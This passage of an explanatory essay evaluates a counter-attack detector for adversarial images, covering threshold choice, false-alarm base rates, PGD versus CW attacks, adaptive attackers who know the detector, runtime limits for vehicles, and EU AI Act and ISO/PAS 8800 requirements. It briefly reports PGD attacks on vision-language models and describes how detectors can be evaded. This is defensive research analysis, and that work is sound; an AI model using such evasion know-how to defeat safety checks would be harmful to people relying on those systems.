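The rule for setting the threshold hardly matters here. For ℓ2, maximizing accuracy lowers the threshold to 0.008225, which misses 14 more attacked images and wrongly flags 17 fewer clean ones. The norm has a much larger effect. ℓ∞ has a respectable AUROC of 96.29%, but at this threshold it flags about one clean image in six.

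In the text of both preprints, Rottmann and colleagues give far better numbers for the same rule: 16 false positives and 56 false negatives out of 10,000 images. Among the norms with 10,000 images in their own table, only ℓ2 comes close to that result, with 208 false positives and 183 false negatives. The table is the one to trust because its counts reproduce the accuracy, recall and precision printed below them, and Rottmann and colleagues also use its accuracy of 96.1% when they compare their detector with others. With 16 false positives and 56 false negatives, accuracy would have been 99.3%.

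The thresholds are not suitable for reuse. Rottmann and colleagues write that ℓ2 distances were much higher than ℓ∞ distances, which peaked at roughly 0.1, but their ℓ2 threshold is the smaller of the two. That threshold may be a squared distance, since the attack minimizes squared distance, in which case the ordinary distance would be about 0.094. The right threshold also depends on the classifier, the images and the attack settings, so each defender has to determine their own.

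They also chose each threshold using the same distances on which they then evaluated it. Each threshold is a single number fitted to thousands of images, so this probably makes the results look only slightly better than they are. A defender can avoid the problem by setting the threshold on one batch of images and measuring the error rates on another.

### How many alarms are real

All these tests used equal numbers of clean and attacked images, and in that mix 95.9% of ℓ2 alarms were correct. Attacks are much rarer in most real systems, so most alarms there can be false even if the detector works just as well.

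If one input in 1,000 is attacked and the ℓ2 error rates on CIFAR-10 carry over, the detector would catch about 963 of the 1,000 attacked images in a million inputs. It would also flag 4.16% of the 999,000 clean images, or about 41,600. Only about 2% of the roughly 42,500 flagged images would be attacked ones.

An alarm multiplies the odds that an image has been attacked by 96.34/4.16, or about 23, whatever the attack rate. If one input in ten is attacked, 72% of alarms are real, but if one in 100 is attacked, only 19% are. An alarm is therefore much stronger evidence where the defender already has reason to expect an attack than in routine traffic.

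If one input in 1,000 is an attack, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 4.16% to about 0.1%, with no loss of detections, for half of the alarms to be real. Lowering the threshold reduces false alarms but also makes the detector miss more attacks. AUROC is almost no help in judging how many more, because a detector that caught nothing at false-alarm rates below 0.1% would lose at most 0.1 percentage points of AUROC.

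It is better to set the threshold according to how many false alarms the system can handle. The defender runs the counter attack on clean images only and sets the threshold so that the tolerable share of them falls below it. This requires no guess about the attacker. The defender then uses attacked images to measure how many attacks the detector catches at that threshold. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, only five of 5,000 clean images would fall below the threshold, too few for a reliable estimate. With 100,000 clean images, about 100 would fall below it, enough to estimate the rate to within about a fifth.

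## Judging the detector for safety-critical use

Rottmann and colleagues tested the detector on standard image collections, with no time limit, against attackers who did not know about it. Anyone using it to protect a safety-critical classifier needs to know how it performs outside those conditions.

### Which attacks it covers

The proof covers attackers who look for the smallest change that fools the classifier, but many attackers have a different goal. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack in robustness tests, tries to maximize the classifier's error within a fixed limit, such as a maximum change of 8/255 to each pixel value. Each step moves the image in a direction that increases the error and then cuts back any change that exceeds the limit, so the attack can continue past the decision boundary.

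In the one-pixel example, with the clean image at 0 and the boundary at 1, a CW attack might stop at 1.01. A PGD attack with a budget of 1.5 can reach 1.5, and the counter attack then has to move the image by 0.5 instead of 0.01. A clean image 0.4 from the boundary would look more suspicious than this attacked one.

In *Attack as Defense*, Zhao and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10. They used 100 test images to estimate how small a change would alter the class of clean and attacked images. Separately, they counted the steps a new BIM attack needed to change each image's class. They then calculated how well this count separated attacked images from clean ones in two set-ups with different classifiers. BIM is essentially PGD without a random starting point, so its row is the best guide to PGD.

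| Images | Estimated distance to boundary | AUROC, first set-up | AUROC, second set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.385 | – | – |
| FGSM (one fixed step) | 0.274 | 71.2% | 89.9% |
| BIM (repeated small steps) | 0.033 | 86.4% | not tested |
| JSMA (changes few pixels) | 0.013 | 95.5% | 98.9% |
| DeepFool (seeks a small change) | not estimated | not tested | 99.0% |
| CW | 0.0005 | 99.8% | 91.8% |

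The distances fit the theory well. CW images were about 770 times closer to the boundary than clean ones, while FGSM images were only 1.4 times closer. In the first set-up, detection was better for attacks whose images were closer to the boundary. Earlier findings also agree with this. Worzyk and Kramer found BIM images the hardest to separate, and Zhou and colleagues found that attacks like CW were easier to detect than less thorough ones.

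In the second set-up, however, CW was harder to detect than JSMA or DeepFool. So a defender can't assume that CW is always easy to detect, at least when the detector counts steps instead of measuring distance. The quality of the classifier matters too. Zhao and colleagues suggest that FGSM did so well in the first set-up because the classifier was only 80.3% accurate, which made its clean images easy to attack as well.

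Black-box attacks can also leave images far from the boundary. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) uses a second attack to recover an image's original class and lists such images among the cases that remain difficult.

None of these tests involved physical attacks, such as stickers on a road sign. A sticker has to work from different distances and angles and in different light, so a competent attacker would leave a generous margin. There is little reason to expect the camera image to lie just past a decision boundary.

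### An attacker who knows about the detector

Rottmann and colleagues explicitly do not claim that the counter attack is impossible to bypass. They left attacks with a higher confidence parameter to future work. They expect the CW attack's efficiency would still make it detectable, but they did not test this. There appears to be no published test of their detector against an adaptive attacker.

The closest evidence comes from related detectors. Besides the low success rate Zhou and colleagues reported, *Attack as Defense* shows the success rate of adaptive attacks falling from 72% to 0% on CIFAR-10 and from 100% to 0% on MNIST. But the defense in those tests combined the fresh-attack detector with adversarial training and a second detector for large changes. The results support using a counter attack as one of several layers, but provide little evidence of how well it would work alone.

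As Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, point out, attackers routinely break new defenses, including several detectors of adversarial examples.

Marro and Lombardi also prove a guarantee that holds whatever the attacker knows. They study a similar check, likewise called Counter-Attack, that attacks each input and flags it if the class changes within a threshold distance. Suppose an attacker changes an image's class by altering it by a distance of at most r. The clean image is then within r of the attacked one and has a different class. A counter attack that always finds the nearest image of another class will therefore move the attacked image by at most r, so the check flags the image if the threshold is at least r.

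This applies to PGD as much as to CW. Rottmann and colleagues' ℓ∞ threshold for CIFAR-10 was 0.0324, slightly more than the common perturbation budget of 8/255 (about 0.0314). Taken at face value, this means that a perfect ℓ∞ counter attack with that threshold would catch every attack within the budget, including adaptive ones. But it would also falsely flag at least 16.3% of clean images, the rate for the CW counter attack at this threshold, because it would never find a longer distance than CW does.

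The ℓ2 detector has fewer false alarms but a much smaller guaranteed range. If its printed threshold is a squared distance, it corresponds to a distance of about 0.094. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, far outside that range.

The CW attack can overestimate the distance and so miss an attacked image. Marro and Lombardi measured this kind of error by comparing a pool of seven simple and iterative attacks, including CW, with an exact solver. On average, the pool overestimated the ℓ∞ distance by only 2% to 5%, and the errors were predictable enough to correct for. However, an exact solver is practical only for very small networks. The networks they tested had between about 2,000 and 80,000 parameters, and the CIFAR-10 ones were at most 56% accurate. They also used clean test images, and an adaptive attacker could look for images on which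 the counter attack does unusually badly.

There is no such guarantee beyond the threshold. Marro and Lombardi prove that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, finding an attack that evades an exact check is harder in the worst case than running the check. They add that finding one can be easy in practice when the attacker's budget is much larger than the threshold. Until someone tests the detector properly, its published detection rates apply only to attackers who are unaware of it.

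### How it compares with other detectors

In Rottmann and colleagues' own comparison, their detector was 96.1% accurate against CW ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, and Zhou and colleagues' was 97.9% accurate. The detectors therefore sorted 3.9% and 2.1% of images wrongly, respectively, though Zhou and colleagues had the stronger classifier. A noise-based test from *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) reached 91.6% accuracy on the same kind of attack.

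The other results are hard to compare with these. Two are AUROC values instead of accuracies, 79.3% and 99.7%, and both are for PGD attacks. Defense-GAN tries to filter out the attack, and its figure is the classifier's accuracy under attack divided by its normal accuracy, which can reach 100% without the system detecting every attack. Rottmann and colleagues think PGD is probably easier than CW for most detectors, but the order may well be reversed for a counter attack. So the comparison shows that the counter attack is competitive on CW attacks, but it can't support a general ranking.

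Later work that uses a fresh attack has gone in two directions. Zhao and colleagues measure the cost of the attack in steps and combine several attacks in one detector. Averaged over the types of input they tested, this combination was right for 99.4% of images on MNIST, 92.3% on CIFAR-10 and 94.5% on ImageNet. They also built a version that needs only clean images to set its threshold, with comparable results. Morimoto and colleagues leave detection to a separate system and use the second attack only to recover the original class. (They describe Rottmann and colleagues' detector as counting iterations, but it measures distance.)

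Most recent detectors work differently. *FeatureLens* (2025) computes 51 features of an image, such as its frequencies, edges and textures, and gives them to a simple classifier. It needs no access to the network under attack. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) presents a detector that covers parts of the image and flags the image if its classification becomes too unstable. This loosely resembles the counter attack but uses no optimization. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) looks for abnormal patterns in a network's inner layers and compares its results with those of two much older detectors of the same type. There is still no common test that would show how the counter attack compares with current detectors.

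For attacks with a fixed budget, a test that uses only the image and takes little compute may be the better choice. *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* reports detection accuracy of 100% on CIFAR-10 and 99.3% on ImageNet for AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, at a budget of 8/255. Such a test could catch some attacks that a counter attack misses, although those rates don't include attackers who know about the test.

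*Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection*, a master's thesis by Rojas (2025), shows how much an attacker's knowledge of the detector matters. It compared a new detector with three established ones, none of them a counter attack. When the attacker knew the detector, every detector tested on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet failed. On pictures of house numbers, the new detector held the attacker to a success rate of around 20%, while the others failed almost completely. This was a severe test, because the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.1, about three times the usual limit. Even so, a high detection rate against unaware attackers is evidently a poor guide to how a detector performs against aware ones.

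Newer vision models are still vulnerable to adversarial attacks. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) used PGD to attack the image inputs of two models that answer questions about pictures, LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision, and both lost accuracy. Llama 3.2 Vision was less accurate on clean images but lost less accuracy under attack. A counter attack doesn't transfer directly to such models because they produce free text and have no fixed classes whose boundaries could be measured.

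### Whether it can run in time

The counter attack ran for up to 1,000 steps per image, and each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network to compute the gradient. A camera that takes 30 images a second leaves 33 milliseconds for each image, so 1,000 steps would have to take no more than 33 microseconds each. At an assumed 5 milliseconds per step, a single run takes five seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 70 meters. The defender also has to repeat the run to find a suitable penalty constant B, and ten runs would take 50 seconds.

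Rottmann and colleagues called the CW attack computationally demanding at 2,048 steps, even for their two-dimensional toy problem. Marro and Lombardi's running times are more encouraging but still too long for driving. The faster version of their pool took about eight hours on one desktop computer to process some 2,300 images on each of 18 small networks. That is roughly 0.7 seconds per image, on networks far smaller than a car's perception network.

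A detector, though, only has to find out whether the class changes within the threshold, not the exact distance, and it can stop attacking a clean image once the class has stayed the same for long enough. On ImageNet, one of Zhao and colleagues' detectors averaged one query to the network for an attacked image and four for a clean one. It caught 95.2% of attacked images and wrongly flagged about 10% of clean ones. On CIFAR-10, the same method needed 14 queries for an attacked image and 65 for a clean one.

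If the search is too short, an attacked image looks farther from the decision boundary than it is, and the detector may miss it. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) explains that an attack gives only an upper limit on this distance, and that more effective attacks take more computing time. The published detection rates for the CW counter attack do not apply to a shortened version.

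The method as published therefore suits tasks that don't need an immediate result, such as checking recorded images after an incident, auditing a data set, or screening photographs when a delay of several seconds is acceptable. It could also examine a few selected images in a vehicle, but the vehicle's system could not rely on it for immediate decisions.

### When the detector flags a clean image

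The detector also flags clean images that lie close to a decision boundary, which is an error for someone investigating tampering. At the ℓ2 false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10, a classifier that handles 30 images a second would produce more than one false alarm per second.

The alarm has some value for someone who wants to know whether to trust a classification, because it correctly indicates that a very small change could alter the answer. Marro and Lombardi take this view. Their check tests whether the classifier is stable around an image, not whether anyone has tampered with it, so a flagged clean image isn't a mistake if the counter attack did find another class nearby. They propose passing flagged inputs to a slower but more robust model, possibly a human, or rejecting them.

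Closeness to a decision boundary is a poor measure of how likely the classifier is to be wrong. The counter attack searches for a short path across the boundary, and ordinary camera noise is very unlikely to push an image in that direction. A network can also be wrong about an image that lies far from any boundary. Rottmann and colleagues don't report whether the classifier was wrong more often on the clean images that the detector flagged. A defender should measure this, which would be easy, before treating an alarm as a sign that the classifier is uncertain. Training the classifier to be more robust may also help, because it tends to move clean images away from the boundary.

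A vehicle also needs a safe way to respond when the detector flags an image. Morimoto and colleagues give the example of an altered stop sign. A car that only discards the image will not stop where it should, but stopping at every flagged sign is also dangerous, because the sign might really be a speed limit. Accepting the class to which the counter attack returns is not reliable enough either, given the return rate of 73% for targeted attacks. The vehicle would need a second source of information, such as a map or another sensor, or a cautious fallback such as slowing down.

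### From image classification to driving

All of Rottmann and colleagues' experiments are on classification, which assigns one class to a whole input, and none of them uses driving data.

Their earlier work does show an interest in driving, however. Rottmann, Gottschalk and colleagues, including researchers from Volkswagen, had already worked on finding errors in semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class such as road, car or pedestrian to every pixel. *Prediction Error Meta Classification in Semantic Segmentation* (2018) presents a method that uses the network's uncertainty to predict which regions of a street scene it has labelled wrongly. Maag, Rottmann and Gottschalk extended this to video in *Time-Dynamic Estimates of the Reliability of Deep Semantic Segmentation Networks* (2019). Both papers are about recognising when a perception system's output is unreliable, and the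 counter attack addresses the same problem for deliberately manipulated inputs.

Applying the detector to segmentation isn't straightforward. A street scene can have two million pixels, and some of them, usually at the edges of objects, are always close to changing class. A counter attack that stopped as soon as any pixel changed class would find a tiny distance on every clean image. The defender would have to choose another criterion, such as requiring a certain share of the pixels or a whole pedestrian to change class, and the proof would need to be adapted to it.

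In *Uncertainty-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation* (2023), Maag and Asja Fischer detect attacks from the uncertainty in the network's normal output, for instance its entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread over the classes. This method requires no second attack and very little extra computation, so it avoids the counter attack's worst practical problem, but it lacks the counter attack's theorem.

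### What the law and the standards ask for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. It calls for measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples where appropriate, but sets no minimum detection rate. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured its accuracy.

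The Act has been in force since August 2024, but its rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026 for listed uses, such as recruitment, and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so a provider should check which dates now apply.

The dates matter less for cars, because Article 15 does not apply to them directly. The Act leaves vehicles to the EU's separate type-approval rules, but the Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new type-approval rules on AI safety components. Manufacturers already have to manage the risk of cyberattacks under UN Regulation No. 155, which has covered all new cars in the EU since July 2024.

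ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It is a publicly available specification, a preliminary document that ISO must review after three years, and it is voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires it. To follow it, a manufacturer must make a reasoned safety case covering what the AI component has to do, why the training and test data are suitable, how the component performed in tests, and how the manufacturer will monitor it on the road. The specification sets no minimum level of adversarial robustness, and a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers security engineering.

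An AUROC of 99% on CIFAR-10 would add little to a vehicle's safety case. An assessor would want detection and false-alarm rates on images from the vehicle's own cameras, for a stated range of attacks that includes adaptive ones. The manufacturer would also have to show that the alarm comes early enough for the vehicle to respond safely.
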